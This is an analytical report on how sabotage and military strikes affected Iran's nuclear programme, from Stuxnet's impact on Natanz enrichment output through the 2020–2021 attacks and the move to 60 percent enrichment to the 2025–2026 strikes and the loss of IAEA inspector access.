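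The table below gives the IAEA's November figures for the main plant at Natanz. The 2011 figures come from the IAEA (2011), and the 2012 figures from World Nuclear News' *Iran continues with enrichment program*, which summarised that year's inspection report. The last row is from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2013).

| November | Cascades installed | Cascades enriching | Total produced since 2007 (kg) | Average per month since the previous row (kg) |
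|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | – | – | 839 | – |
| 2009 | 53 | 24 | 1,808 | 80 |
| 2010 | 54 | 29 | 3,183 | 122 |
| 2011 | 54 | 37 | 4,922 | 145 |
| 2012 | 61 | – | 7,611 | about 220 |
| 2013 | 90 | 52 | 10,357 | about 230 |

*Kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched up to 5 percent, and cascades of IR-1 centrifuges. The 2010 total runs to 31 October. The monthly averages are simple division.*

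Jones's monthly figures are lower than these because he counts only the uranium in the gas, which is about two-thirds of its weight.

The Cato Institute writes that Iran's stockpile reached 8,271 kilograms in 2013, but the IAEA (2013) gives that figure as the total Iran had produced, of which 5,974 kilograms remained. In November 2013 Iran had produced 10,357 kilograms and still held 7,154. It had fed nearly all the rest into the cascades that made 20 percent uranium, which brought it closer to weapons-grade uranium.

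The totals are more reliable than the counts of machines. FAS's *Increased Safeguards at Natanz* explains that inspectors checked the totals at yearly inventories and relied on Iranian logbooks in between. According to an American diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks (2009), Nackaerts, an IAEA official, said the agency assumed that all 164 machines in a working cascade were running because it had no information about crashed ones.

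This weakens Jones's finding about output per machine. If many centrifuges inside the "working" cascades of 2009 had crashed, the remaining ones were each producing more than his figures suggest. Iran would then have achieved part of the 75 percent improvement by replacing broken machines rather than by making sound ones work better.

### Output achieved, or output that would have been

The security company Kaspersky Lab suggested early on that Stuxnet might have set Iran back five years or more. American officials said Iran was three to five years from a weapon, and some journalists attributed this to the cyberattack. Jones ridiculed the idea that losing about a fifth of the working cascades could multiply the time to a bomb by three or more. According to the Cato Institute, later assessments found that the whole programme was delayed by a matter of months.

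Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) called the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". It relied on the IAEA's inventories, which show the plant doing better every year, including the year of the supposed damage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* quotes her conceding that "perhaps growth could have occurred at an even faster rate" but insisting that there had been no setback. Barzashka compares Iran's output with its own earlier output, which shows no loss, but net delay is measured against what Iran would have produced without the sabotage.

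Jones calculates that if output had fallen in step with the number of cascades, Iran would have lost about four months of production over 18 months of reduced operation. He dismisses this loss because production rose. But Iran might have achieved the same increase in output per cascade with 30 cascades as it did with 23, in which case it still produced less than it would have without the reduction.

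Albright and colleagues accept that Iran's output of enriched uranium rose, but note that it stayed far below what Iran had designed the machines to achieve. They conclude that the attackers failed if they wanted to destroy every centrifuge, but may have succeeded for a while if they wanted to delay the plant's progress without being noticed. The number of installed cascades fits that view. Iran had installed machines for 44 cascades in May 2009 and 53 in November, but only 54 two years later, although enriched uranium continued to accumulate.

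The political scientist Jon Lindsay reached a similar view in *Security Studies* in 2013. He concluded, as quoted by the Cato Institute, that Stuxnet produced at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate". Monthly output never fell by more than a kilogram between the periods Jones measured, so the slow-down can only mean that output was lower for a time than it would otherwise have been. Output was flat from June to October 2009, when more cascades should have been coming into use.

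Jones's figures allow a rough estimate of the delay. He reckoned that 1,900 kilograms of 3.5 percent uranium, if enriched further, would yield enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Iran had about 1,220 kilograms on 22 November 2009 and passed 1,900 in August 2010, with each working cascade producing about 3.4 kilograms a month. The table shows how much sooner Iran would have reached 1,900 kilograms if more cascades had been running.

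| Cascades running | Output a month | Time to reach 1,900 kg | Implied delay from the sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 or 24, as happened | 80 kg | 8.5 months | none |
| 30, as in May 2009 | 102 kg | 6.6 months | about 2 months |
| 36, the same share of installed cascades as in May 2009 | 122 kg | 5.5 months | about 3 months |
| 53, every installed cascade | 180 kg | 3.8 months | nearly 5 months |

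*Kilograms of uranium, counted from 22 November 2009. Any loss before that date would add a little to each delay.*

The last row overstates the delay. Iran habitually left many cascades idle, and in November 2013 it was running 52 of 90. A delay of two or three months is more plausible, but that estimate also assumes that each cascade would have improved as much without the sabotage. If Iran raised its output per cascade because the breakdowns forced it to replace worn machines and run only its best cascades, the delay was shorter, and there may have been none. Nobody outside Iran has the records to show whether this happened.

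The length of the delay also depends on Iran's goal. Iran needed only a few months of modest output to make enough material for one bomb. The delay was greater if it wanted to fill the plant's planned 144 cascades, because it added hardly any for two years. But Iran may have had other reasons to wait, since the UN Security Council imposed new restrictions on it in June 2010 and it already had about 25 more cascades installed than it was using.

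Even the trend before the attack is uncertain. Albright and Shire (2009) calculated that Iran's daily output had risen 20 percent in the months to May 2009, whereas Jones's figures for the same months show almost no growth. The flat output after the machines failed looks like damage if output had been climbing quickly, but much like the earlier months if it had barely been growing.

There was also no sabotage-free period for comparison. Before Stuxnet, a foreign intelligence service had reportedly tampered with some Turkish-made equipment at the Natanz pilot plant. Lindsay came to see Stuxnet as one part of two decades of secret campaigns, according to an announcement by the Hertie School, a university in Berlin.

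### Did the sabotage make Iran speed up?

The Cato Institute infers from Iran's rising output that the cyberattacks spurred it to produce more. It also writes that Iran increased its number of operating centrifuges during the attacks, but IAEA figures show the number fell by almost a quarter between May 2009 and January 2010 and had not quite recovered by November 2010.

The timing also weakens the idea that the sabotage led Iran to speed up enrichment. Monthly output rose most between late November 2009 and January 2010, when the machines were failing but the malware would not be discovered for another six months. Unless Iran had secretly identified the attack, it was responding to breakdowns of unknown origin, and its operators would have had reason to run the surviving cascades harder whatever the cause. Trita Parsi, who interviewed Iranian officials, offers the broader explanation that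 Iran expanded its programme to show the West that coercion would not work. That explanation would apply to sanctions and threats of war as much as to malware.

Barzashka claims that Stuxnet was "of net benefit" to Iran if its government wanted a bomb or at least the potential to build one, because of two side effects. Iran became more careful about protecting its facilities, and foreigners who believed the attack had caused a major setback left Iran to progress quietly. Her claim does not depend on the attack having raised output. Datamation's *Stuxnet May Have Strengthened Iran's Nuclear Capabilities* reports the related claim that the malware exposed weak points that Iran would otherwise have missed.

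This is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, so the year-on-year growth she cites against the "setback" story cannot prove it. To show a net benefit, she would need evidence that Iran's better security prevented later damage, or that foreign governments eased their pressure because of Stuxnet. American officials did talk of longer timelines, but Jones had already criticised their estimate in April 2010, before the malware was public. The officials based it on the plant's technical troubles, which Stuxnet may have caused, though they did not name it.

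### Hardening, documented and inferred

Ahmadinejad claimed that Iranian experts had found the attack and taken steps to prevent another. Inspectors could confirm that Iran had replaced centrifuges and that it had stopped the plant in November 2010. They also saw that Iran had enlarged six cascades from 164 machines to 174 by that month, and 12 by the following February (IAEA, 2011). The larger cascades could enrich more uranium, but they gave no obvious protection against malware.

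There is much less evidence about the control systems. Albright and colleagues write that Siemens, the German company that made the controllers, stopped selling them to Iran after the IAEA found that Iran had probably diverted some to its nuclear programme. Any controllers Iran got later must have been smuggled. Iran never let inspectors see the equipment closely enough to identify it, so they could not have known whether Iran changed the controllers after 2010. In December 2010, Western specialists doubted that the plant was free of Stuxnet.

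Iran had already switched several times between foreign makers of the equipment that drives centrifuge motors, because it bought illicitly and had to take whatever was available. This may have accidentally protected part of the plant. Stuxnet acted only when it found enough equipment of certain makes, and Albright and colleagues suggest that this could be why unit A24 showed no obvious damage.

The evidence that Iran improved its network security is Barzashka's judgment that the Iranians had grown more cautious. Her inference is sensible, since almost any operator would tighten its rules on removable drives after such an episode. But she doesn't describe the measures, so nobody can estimate how much they hindered enrichment. The growth in output after 2010 suggests that the effect was small.

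Iran's cyberattacks are easier to document than its defences. The Cato Institute lists several waves of attacks on American banks and one on the Saudi oil company Aramco, and argues that Stuxnet motivated them. Leon Panetta, then the American defence secretary, described the campaign as probably the most destructive the private sector had yet suffered. In January 2013 an American general warned publicly about Iran's growing cyber forces. The timing is consistent with retaliation for Stuxnet, but the United States was also tightening financial sanctions in those years, and banks would have been a natural target for retaliation against sanctions.

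Iran kept allowing IAEA inspections at Natanz after Stuxnet was discovered. Inspectors carried out a full inventory there in October 2010, three months after the discovery, and another in 2013. The main restrictions on their work dated from 2007, when Iran barred 38 inspectors and stopped giving early notice of new plants.

### What Iran had already planned

The best-known example of Iranian hardening is the enrichment plant at Fordow, built near Qom on a site Iran had originally prepared for emergency shelters. Iran declared the plant to the IAEA on 21 September 2009, a few months into the decline at Natanz. The timing suggests a possible link but does not establish one.

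Iran's account, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), puts the decision earlier. Iran said that threats of military attack had led it to look for a place where enrichment could continue if Natanz were bombed, and that its atomic agency had received the Fordow site in the second half of 2007. Other IAEA member states alleged that design work had begun in 2006. Satellite images showed construction from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. When inspectors visited in October 2009, construction was at an advanced stage, and the building had pipes and mounting pads but no centrifuges.

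Iran had a reason to prefer the later date. Until March 2007 it had accepted a rule that a state must report a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. The IAEA held that the rule still applied afterwards, but even on Iran's reading, failing to report a 2006 decision would have broken it. Both dates are well before the failures of 2009, so Stuxnet cannot explain why Iran began building Fordow. Earlier sabotage might have contributed to the decision, but Iran mentions only military attack in its letter.

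Iran repeatedly changed Fordow's stated purpose. It first declared a plant for enrichment up to 5 percent, added research in September 2010, and by January 2012 had settled on making 20 percent uranium there as well. Moving that work into a protected site made the most sensitive part of the programme harder to bomb. Stuxnet and the growing threat of air strikes may each have influenced the change. The opening date did not move: Iran told the IAEA in 2009 that the plant would be running in 2011, and it began production in December 2011.

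Iran also announced before December 2009 that it would build ten more enrichment plants. This would have been large-scale dispersal, but the announcement too came before the discovery of Stuxnet, and the IAEA was still asking for details in November 2013.

Between August and October 2009 Iran was also testing more advanced centrifuges, with a small cascade of the IR-2m and single IR-4 machines. By November 2013 it had installed 1,008 IR-2m centrifuges at Natanz but had not yet put uranium into any of them. Installation of all types had nearly stopped since August, according to the Arms Control Association's *The November IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2013), and later in November Iran agreed with six world powers to freeze parts of the programme.

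## Natanz 2020 and 2021: sabotage and the move to 60 percent enrichment

The freeze of November 2013 led to the nuclear deal of 2015. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. A year later, Iran began to drop its commitments. In July 2019 it exceeded the deal's 3.67 percent enrichment cap, enriching to as much as 5 percent, and that November it restarted enrichment at Fordow. In January 2020 it announced that it would accept no further limits on its operations.

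Iran had been expanding its nuclear programme for a year when the first of four attacks hit in July 2020. The other three had taken place by June 2021. Iran responded by burying workshops, enriching uranium to higher levels and restricting inspectors, but it might have done some of this anyway.

### Four attacks in twelve months

On 2 July 2020 an explosion wrecked the Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center, an above-ground building at Natanz where workers assembled rotors, the fast-spinning cores of centrifuges. Iran had opened it in 2018 to mass-produce advanced centrifuges. Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *Video Walk-Through of Iran's New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center*, put its capacity at several thousand a year. Albright, Burkhard and Pabian (2020), in *Damage to the Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center (ICAC) at Natanz*, judged from satellite pictures taken two and three days after the blast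 that the main hall was probably beyond repair. Iran International's *Natanz nuclear site explosion was much more severe than initially reported* quotes their finding that nearly three-quarters of the hall was gone.

Iranian officials soon admitted that the loss would slow work on advanced centrifuges. *Iran Admits Serious Damage to Natanz Nuclear Site, Setting Back Program* (Fassihi, Pérez-Peña and Bergman, 2020) reported that the officials put the delay at months, while the Council on Foreign Relations cited estimates of up to two years. Salehi, again head of Iran's atomic agency, told parliament that security officials had identified the cause but would not announce it yet.

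In November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a senior nuclear official, in an ambush on his motorcade. The Washington Institute's *Iran Nuclear Watchdog Report Suggests Impact of Suspected Israeli Sabotage* calls his death a significant setback but does not say what it delayed, and production figures do not capture the loss of his knowledge. In December Iran's parliament passed a law that called for more advanced centrifuges and less inspection.

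The attack of 11 April 2021 on the underground Natanz plant cut off both its main and emergency backup power. A sudden blackout can wreck centrifuges because they spin so fast. Estimates of the damage varied widely. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Abbas Araghchi, Iran's chief negotiator, spoke of 60 centrifuges that "may have been damaged". It also relayed Israeli press reports of a setback of at least nine months. Araghchi had reason to play down the damage, and the Israeli sources to exaggerate it.

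Inspectors' counts are a better guide. The IAEA found 35 cascades enriching at the plant on 3 April. Its quarterly report from the end of May, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), lists 20 on 24 May. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021), from the Institute for Science and International Security, concluded that the attack appeared to have destroyed 18 cascades, comprising half of the IR-1s and half of the IR-2ms. At about 170 centrifuges per cascade, that is roughly 3,000 centrifuges, or fifty times Araghchi's figure.

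The real number was probably lower. The institute inferred that the idle cascades had been destroyed, but a cascade can also be idle because its power has not been restored. Only four IR-2m cascades had been running on 3 April, so some of the three idle ones may never have started. There is less ambiguity about the plant's output of low-enriched uranium, which fell by more than half.

The last attack, in June 2021, hit a workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran, that made rotor tubes and bellows, the flexible joints between the tubes. The Times of Israel's *IAEA says its equipment in Iran was damaged in blast* describes it as a reported drone attack. According to SpaceWar, Iranian state media first announced that the authorities had thwarted a sabotage operation. But Bloomberg (2021) reported that satellite images showed pieces of the roof missing, and that one of the IAEA's four cameras there was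 destroyed and another badly damaged. Iran blamed Israel for this attack too.

### Moving the work underground

Iran decided in the summer of 2020 to replace the assembly hall. That September, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026), Salehi said that work had begun on a larger hall "in the heart of the mountain near Natanz". The site is Mount Kolang, which Americans call Pickaxe Mountain, about two kilometres south of the enrichment plant. In *Looking for Evidence of the Construction of Iran's New Centrifuge Assembly* (2020), Albright and his colleagues found little there by October except a gunnery range that builders had turned into a staging area. They thought it unlikely that Iran could finish the hall in 2021, because building underground is harder.

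In mid-2022 American officials did not expect the hall to open that year or the next, and other officials mentioned unexpected trouble with the excavation. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), tracked the work through six years of radar and optical images. Construction was heavy until April 2024 and then slowed. From January 2026 road traffic was heavier than at any earlier time, and builders strengthened the entrances and removed excavated rock. CSIS takes this to mean that Iran has probably moved from digging to fitting out the interior.

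The entrances bend in a U, which keeps a missile from flying straight down the tunnel and weakens shock waves. Estimates of the depth range from 80 to 100 metres, and the largest American bunker-busting bomb reportedly penetrates about 60. CSIS warns that the depth estimates are based on the volume of rock Iran has removed, which would be much the same whether the tunnels run down, up or sideways.

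Nobody outside Iran knows what the site is for. It could still be the assembly hall, but it could also be an enrichment plant or a place for work closer to weapons, such as making uranium metal. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that Iran had informed the agency in 2021 of an "intention to conduct nuclear activities" there. But in May 2021 Iran had told the agency that it had no plan to build a new nuclear facility in the near future. The two statements are compatible if Iran planned at the time only to assemble centrifuges, since an assembly hall holds no uranium.

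Israeli intelligence claimed in July 2026 that Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges into the tunnels the previous autumn. Albright thought this likely, while CSIS could neither confirm nor refute it and doubted that the site was ready for enrichment. Iran says no nuclear activity is taking place there but has kept inspectors out. American bombers did not strike the mountain in June 2025. In late November 2026, Trump said the United States would "absolutely" hit it in any new round of attacks, but added that the United States had seen no real activity there recently (Cook, 2026, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*).

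Because the mountain facility would take years to build, Iran also commissioned a small assembly workshop in April 2021. Albright and Burkhard used the windows visible in an official video to place it in the half-basement of an office building at Natanz. They estimated its output at no more than several hundred centrifuges a year.

In January 2022, Iran notified the IAEA that it would make centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows at Esfahan instead of at its Karaj workshop, Sawt Beirut International (2022) reported. In April it moved the Karaj machines to Natanz, where Iran told the IAEA they began operating on 13 April. By the end of the month they were inside the underground enrichment plant, according to Murphy (2022). A spokesman for Iran's atomic agency attributed the move to the "terrorist operation" at Karaj, Reuters' *Iran* (2022) reported.

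Sabotage probably caused both moves underground. Iran decided to build the mountain hall within weeks of losing the surface hall, which had served the same purpose and had opened only two years earlier. Without the sabotage, it had no obvious reason to build another so soon. Iran could also have returned the Karaj machines to a repaired building. Talks and sanctions explain neither choice well, since burying a workshop wins few concessions from a negotiating partner.

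These moves did little to disperse Iran's facilities. Before the attacks, Iran made parts at Karaj and assembled them at Natanz. By the spring of 2022, the machines from Karaj, the temporary assembly workshop, the main enrichment plant and the future mountain hall were all within a few kilometres of one another. Iran had given up distance between sites for the protection of being underground. The planned workshop at Esfahan might have been an exception, but the IAEA could not tell whether it was making anything.

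### The climb to 60 percent

| Start | Highest level | Events shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | 5% | Renewed American sanctions; Iran starts to leave the deal |
| January 2021 | 20% | Killing of Fakhrizadeh; the December 2020 law |
| April 2021 | 60% | Power failure at Natanz; talks in Vienna |

The December 2020 law required Iran to install 1,000 IR-6 centrifuges by late 2021 and curtailed inspections. Iran began enriching to 20 percent at Fordow on 4 January 2021, using six cascades of IR-1s linked in three pairs and fed with uranium already enriched to 5 percent. By early April it claimed to be halfway to its goal of 120 kilograms of 20 percent uranium a year. Part of the acceleration that followed the April 2021 sabotage at Natanz had therefore begun before the attack.

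The IAEA reported that on 14 April, a day after Iran announced the 60 percent plan, inspectors found the equipment almost ready. On 17 April they verified that production had started, at a level Iran declared as 55.3 percent. Iran did this in the pilot plant at Natanz, which is above ground and does not seem to have been damaged in the attack. This put its most sensitive enrichment in a building much easier to bomb than Fordow or the main plant.

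Iran at first produced only tiny quantities of 60 percent uranium. *Iran Starts Enriching Uranium to 60%, Its Highest Level Ever* (Gambrell, 2021) reported Salehi's announcement that the rate was 9 grams an hour and would soon fall to 5. The IAEA's measurements imply an average of about 5 grams an hour until 3 May, and Iran's estimates imply less than 4 from then until 21 May, counting the weight of the gas. By 22 May Iran had 2.4 kilograms of uranium at 60 percent. This contained about a tenth of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb, which takes around 15 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent, according to the Washington Institute.

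Producing those 2.4 kilograms had nevertheless taken nearly all the enrichment work needed to make them weapons-grade. Engineers measure the effort of separating the two isotopes as separative work. The Arms Control Association says that enriching to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the work of reaching weapons grade. The standard formula gives 89 percent if the plant starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste. For 60 percent uranium, it gives between 97 and 98 percent.

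By June 2025 Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent had grown to about 440 kilograms, an average of about 9 kilograms a month over four years, compared with roughly 2 a month in the first five weeks. At the early pace, Iran would have had only about 100 kilograms. More than three-quarters of the stock therefore came from later decisions to produce faster, and the April 2021 blackout explains those decisions much less well than it explains the start of production.

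In April 2021 Iran also promised to install 1,000 more centrifuges at Natanz. Araghchi announced them two days after the attack, together with replacements for the damaged machines. But the IAEA reported that a notice from Iran dated 9 April, two days before the attack, already provided for 1,024 additional IR-1s. This suggests that Iran planned the expansion before the attack, but the evidence is not conclusive. Iran dated the notice itself, and the IAEA received it on 12 April, the day after the attack. Araghchi also said the new machines had 50 percent more capacity, which does not fit the old IR-1.

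The IAEA wrote that a second notice, dated 17 April, added four cascades (696 machines) of the more advanced IR-4. This addition may well have been a response to the attack, but as of 24 May Iran had not begun to install the additional IR-1s or IR-4s.

### What inspectors lost

Iran made its largest cut in monitoring before the power failure. On 23 February 2021, under the December law, it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets the IAEA visit places where a state has not declared nuclear material. It also stopped applying the rule requiring early notice of new plants, as it had in 2007. Inspectors could still visit Natanz and Fordow regularly but no longer every day on request. Iran stopped reporting how many rotor tubes and bellows it made.

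A temporary arrangement softened this. The IAEA's cameras at the centrifuge workshops kept recording, but Iran held the recordings and would hand them over if the nuclear deal resumed. The agency hoped to use them later to reconstruct what had happened in the meantime. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the arrangement ran for three months, was extended by one, and ended on 24 June 2021. After that, Iran kept the equipment running but for months would not let inspectors service it.

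The attack on Karaj made the situation worse. Iran took down all four cameras there and showed them to inspectors on 4 September, but the destroyed camera's storage unit was missing, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring*. On 12 September, Iran and the IAEA agreed that inspectors could service their equipment. The IAEA reported that they did so everywhere except Karaj, where Iran turned them away on 26 September.

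In November, Iran told the agency that its authorities were investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras, a possibility Grossi "categorically" rejected, according to AFP's *IAEA denies its cameras had role in Iran nuclear site attack* (2021). The suspicion may have been sincere, since a camera inside a secret workshop is an obvious worry after an attack. But in September Mohammad Eslami, Salehi's successor, had given a different reason for removing the cameras. iNFOnews quotes him as saying that they were unnecessary because the other parties had not kept their commitments. Both explanations could be true, and Eslami was speaking to a domestic audience.

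In December Iran agreed to let the agency put cameras back at Karaj, though Business Recorder reported that the agreement did not cover the missing footage. Because of the attack, inspectors therefore lost about six months of monitoring at the workshop and an unknown amount of footage. The law caused the wider loss of data. Crisis Group reported that Iran's envoy in Vienna confirmed in April 2022 that Iran would keep the memory cards until the deal resumed. Sabotage had little to do with the decision to begin removing IAEA cameras altogether in early June 2022, when the agency's board was censuring Iran for failing to meet its inspection obligations.

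As a result, well before the open attacks of June 2025, nobody outside Iran could say how many advanced centrifuges the country had built or where it kept them. Albright and Burkhard had pointed out in 2022 that the number would be hard to establish. Estimates of what the sabotage achieved have to leave out any centrifuges Iran built unobserved.

### Did the sabotage cause the step to 60 percent?

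Iran had threatened to enrich to 60 percent before the explosion, giving naval propulsion as the reason. In their annual threat assessment, published on 9 April, two days before the explosion, the American intelligence agencies judged that Iran would consider enriching to 60 percent unless it received sanctions relief. On 10 April President Hassan Rouhani ordered technicians to start feeding gas into a pilot cascade of 164 IR-6s at Natanz, apparently the cascade that helped make the first 60 percent uranium a week later. Iran therefore already had the idea and the machines, but no published document shows that it had already decided to use them to enrich to 60 percent that month.

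Early changes to the cascade layout suggest a hurried decision. On 14 April inspectors saw technicians preparing to enrich in one cascade and pass its waste to another. By 17 April the technicians were instead feeding both cascades in parallel, and they changed the arrangement again on 21 April and 10 May. If Iran had prepared for a long time, it would probably have settled on a layout before starting, though it may also have been using the occasion to experiment.

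Rouhani called the step a direct response to the attack. RFE/RL's *European Powers Slam Iran For 'Dangerous' Enrichment Move* (2021) reports that he told Israel it had wanted Iran to come to the talks empty-handed but "our hands are full". On 20 April, a government spokesman said the move demonstrated Iran's ability to respond to sabotage. Araghchi and Iran's envoy to the IAEA gave another reason, that Iran needed the uranium to make medical isotopes.

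The medical explanation is weak. Britain, France and Germany found no credible civilian need for enrichment at this level, and SIPRI saw no realistic use for the material. Even if Iran wanted isotopes, it had wanted them before 11 April, so that does not explain the timing. Rouhani's explanation fits the timing much better, though it also served him by putting the blame on Israel.

American sanctions explain the general direction of Iran's programme after 2019, when it passed the deal's limits without any recent sabotage. The December law explains the advanced centrifuges and the 20 percent enrichment better than it explains the move to 60 percent. Parliament passed the law within weeks of Fakhrizadeh's death, which may have won it votes. But the law required a set number of a particular centrifuge model by a set date, which looks more like an existing plan than something legislators drafted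 in response to his death. It also dealt with sanctions relief, an old grievance, and not with protecting scientists.

The most serious rival explanation is that Iran wanted something to bargain with in the Vienna talks. SIPRI read the move to 60 percent as a political message that Iran had gone as far as it could without making weapons-grade uranium. Its evidence was that Iran slowed production almost as soon as it had started, apparently so that the waste from the 60 percent cascade would match what its 20 percent production could absorb. Iran seemed to care more about showing that it could make the material than about having much of it. SIPRI also noted that Iran could easily reverse the move.

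Both explanations can be right. Iran had a reason to bargain before 11 April, but it had entered the talks at 20 percent and they were going fairly well, so a sudden jump would have made it look as if it was spoiling them. The sabotage gave Iran an excuse, so the step did it less diplomatic damage than it would have without the attack. A European official told Reuters that the enrichment made negotiation harder but described the attack as "deliberate sabotage", and the talks resumed within days.

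The sabotage probably determined when Iran moved to 60 percent enrichment. Sanctions would probably have led to the same step later if the talks had failed, and the talks had still not succeeded a year after the attack. The attack therefore sped up the move, but perhaps only by months. If the talks had succeeded quickly, Iran might never have taken the step, and the attack's effect would be much larger. The Arms Control Association thought the attackers may have wanted to derail the negotiations. If so, a provocative Iranian response may have benefited them, and it would be a mistake to count it simply as a failure of the operation.

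SIPRI's word "reversible" was fair in April 2021, but only for the 60 percent uranium itself, which Iran could dilute or ship abroad. Iran would still know how to make it. The Institute for Science and International Security noted that by enriching from 5 percent almost to 60 in a single cascade, skipping the usual step at 20, Iran was probably learning lessons it could use if it decided to make weapons-grade uranium.

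### The case that sabotage bought time

The best evidence of delay concerns the advanced centrifuges. The December law required 1,000 IR-6s by late 2021, but Iran had installed only about 545 by late May 2022. IR-4 cascades at Natanz were also well behind schedule. Albright and Burkhard trace these delays to the July 2020 explosion, because the hall it destroyed could have assembled that many centrifuges within months, while the temporary workshop could assemble only a few hundred a year.

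Their explanation is plausible, but there were other causes. They also describe design changes to the IR-6, including new end caps and possibly metal bellows in place of the carbon-fibre ones that Iran had found hard to make. If the design was still unfinished, even an intact hall would have had fewer good rotors to assemble. The attack on Karaj also stopped one source of parts. Legislators set the deadline, so Iran's engineers might have missed it even in a year without attacks.

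Iran chose to rebuild inside a mountain partly because it feared another explosion, and that choice added to the delay. It had a working surface hall by 2018, but eight years later it still had no large hall to replace the one the explosion destroyed, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, which judged in 2026 that the tunnel site was not yet operating. Rebuilding on the surface would have been much quicker, if Israel had then left the building alone.

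The power failure of April 2021 caused a shorter delay. The Institute for Science and International Security calculated breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It found a minimum of 2.3 months in late May, compared with 1.75 months if there had been no explosion. The difference is about two and a half weeks, though the institute rounds it to a month. The delay may have been longer, since the institute thought the true breakout time after the explosion could exceed its minimum. The Washington Institute noted that Iran may only just have recovered from the 2020 explosion when the blackout came, so the delays probably added up.

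However, the stock of 60 percent uranium shortened Iran's remaining route to a bomb as it grew. The sabotage had mainly reduced the number of Iran's centrifuges, and Iran responded by enriching to a higher level, which took few machines. In late May 2021 a single cascade of 164 IR-6s was producing all of Iran's 60 percent uranium, with 189 other centrifuges re-enriching its waste. The cascade was fed from a stock of 5 percent uranium that Iran had built up before the attack and that the power failure did not affect.

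## Iran after the open attacks of 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel began openly bombing Iran's nuclear programme, which by most accounts it had been sabotaging covertly for years. The United States joined on 22 June, and both countries began attacking again on 28 February 2026. The programme is therefore one of the few to have suffered both kinds of attack. Iran's responses to them can be compared only roughly, because the open attacks did far more damage and the fighting has not fully stopped.

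### What the attacks hit

According to the IAEA, the June 2025 attacks affected seven facilities holding nuclear material: the enrichment plant at Fordow, the main and pilot plants at Natanz, and four plants at Isfahan that process uranium or make fuel. The attacks also hit an unfinished heavy-water reactor at Khondab. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, compared with at most 3,000 destroyed by the April 2021 power failure at Natanz.

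The second war began two days after Grossi attended indirect talks between American and Iranian negotiators in Geneva. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that the opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. As far as satellites can show, this war did less new damage to nuclear sites than the first. In March the IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant and severe damage to a heavy-water production plant.

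According to Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026), a truce followed in April and a memorandum in June, but the United States later resumed its strikes, accusing Iran of breaking the terms on the Strait of Hormuz. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reported that American aircraft hit a missile site on Qeshm Island on 17 November.

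### How inspectors lost access

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025 for their safety; Iran had not expelled them. On 2 July Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a law suspending cooperation, but inspectors were back at the Bushehr nuclear power plant by the end of August. On 9 September Grossi and Araghchi, by then foreign minister, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting every declared facility.

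The Cairo agreement soon failed. UN sanctions returned on 28 September at the request of Britain, France and Germany. Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025) reports that Iran said it would suspend the agreement, although Pezeshkian promised that Iran would stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 20 November the IAEA's board passed a resolution requesting regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran terminated the agreement the same day.

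Iran still admitted inspectors to sites that had not been bombed. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated the day before the second war, reports that inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once since June 2025. The thirteenth was a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material. Inspectors had not visited any of the eight facilities that the agency knew the attacks had affected, or a ninth that Iran said had been hit.

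This division is the best evidence that the attacks caused the loss of access. Sanctions and the board's resolutions applied to the whole programme, so they do not explain why Iran admitted inspectors to one group of sites and kept them out of the other. Inspections stopped everywhere after 28 February 2026, and inspectors have since returned only to Bushehr, in June and September.

Some gaps in inspectors' knowledge predate the attacks. Iran shut the IAEA out of its centrifuge workshops in February 2021, so the agency could not have counted Iran's centrifuges even without the attacks. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) notes that the agency had admitted in May 2025, before the attacks, that it no longer had continuous knowledge of the programme.

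Iran says it cannot accept normal inspections while it is under threat. In November 2026 it complained to the IAEA about the American president's public threats against its nuclear facilities, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, suspected that the agency wanted to measure how well American weapons had worked. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that Eslami added a condition on 29 November, that the agency must first condemn the strikes.

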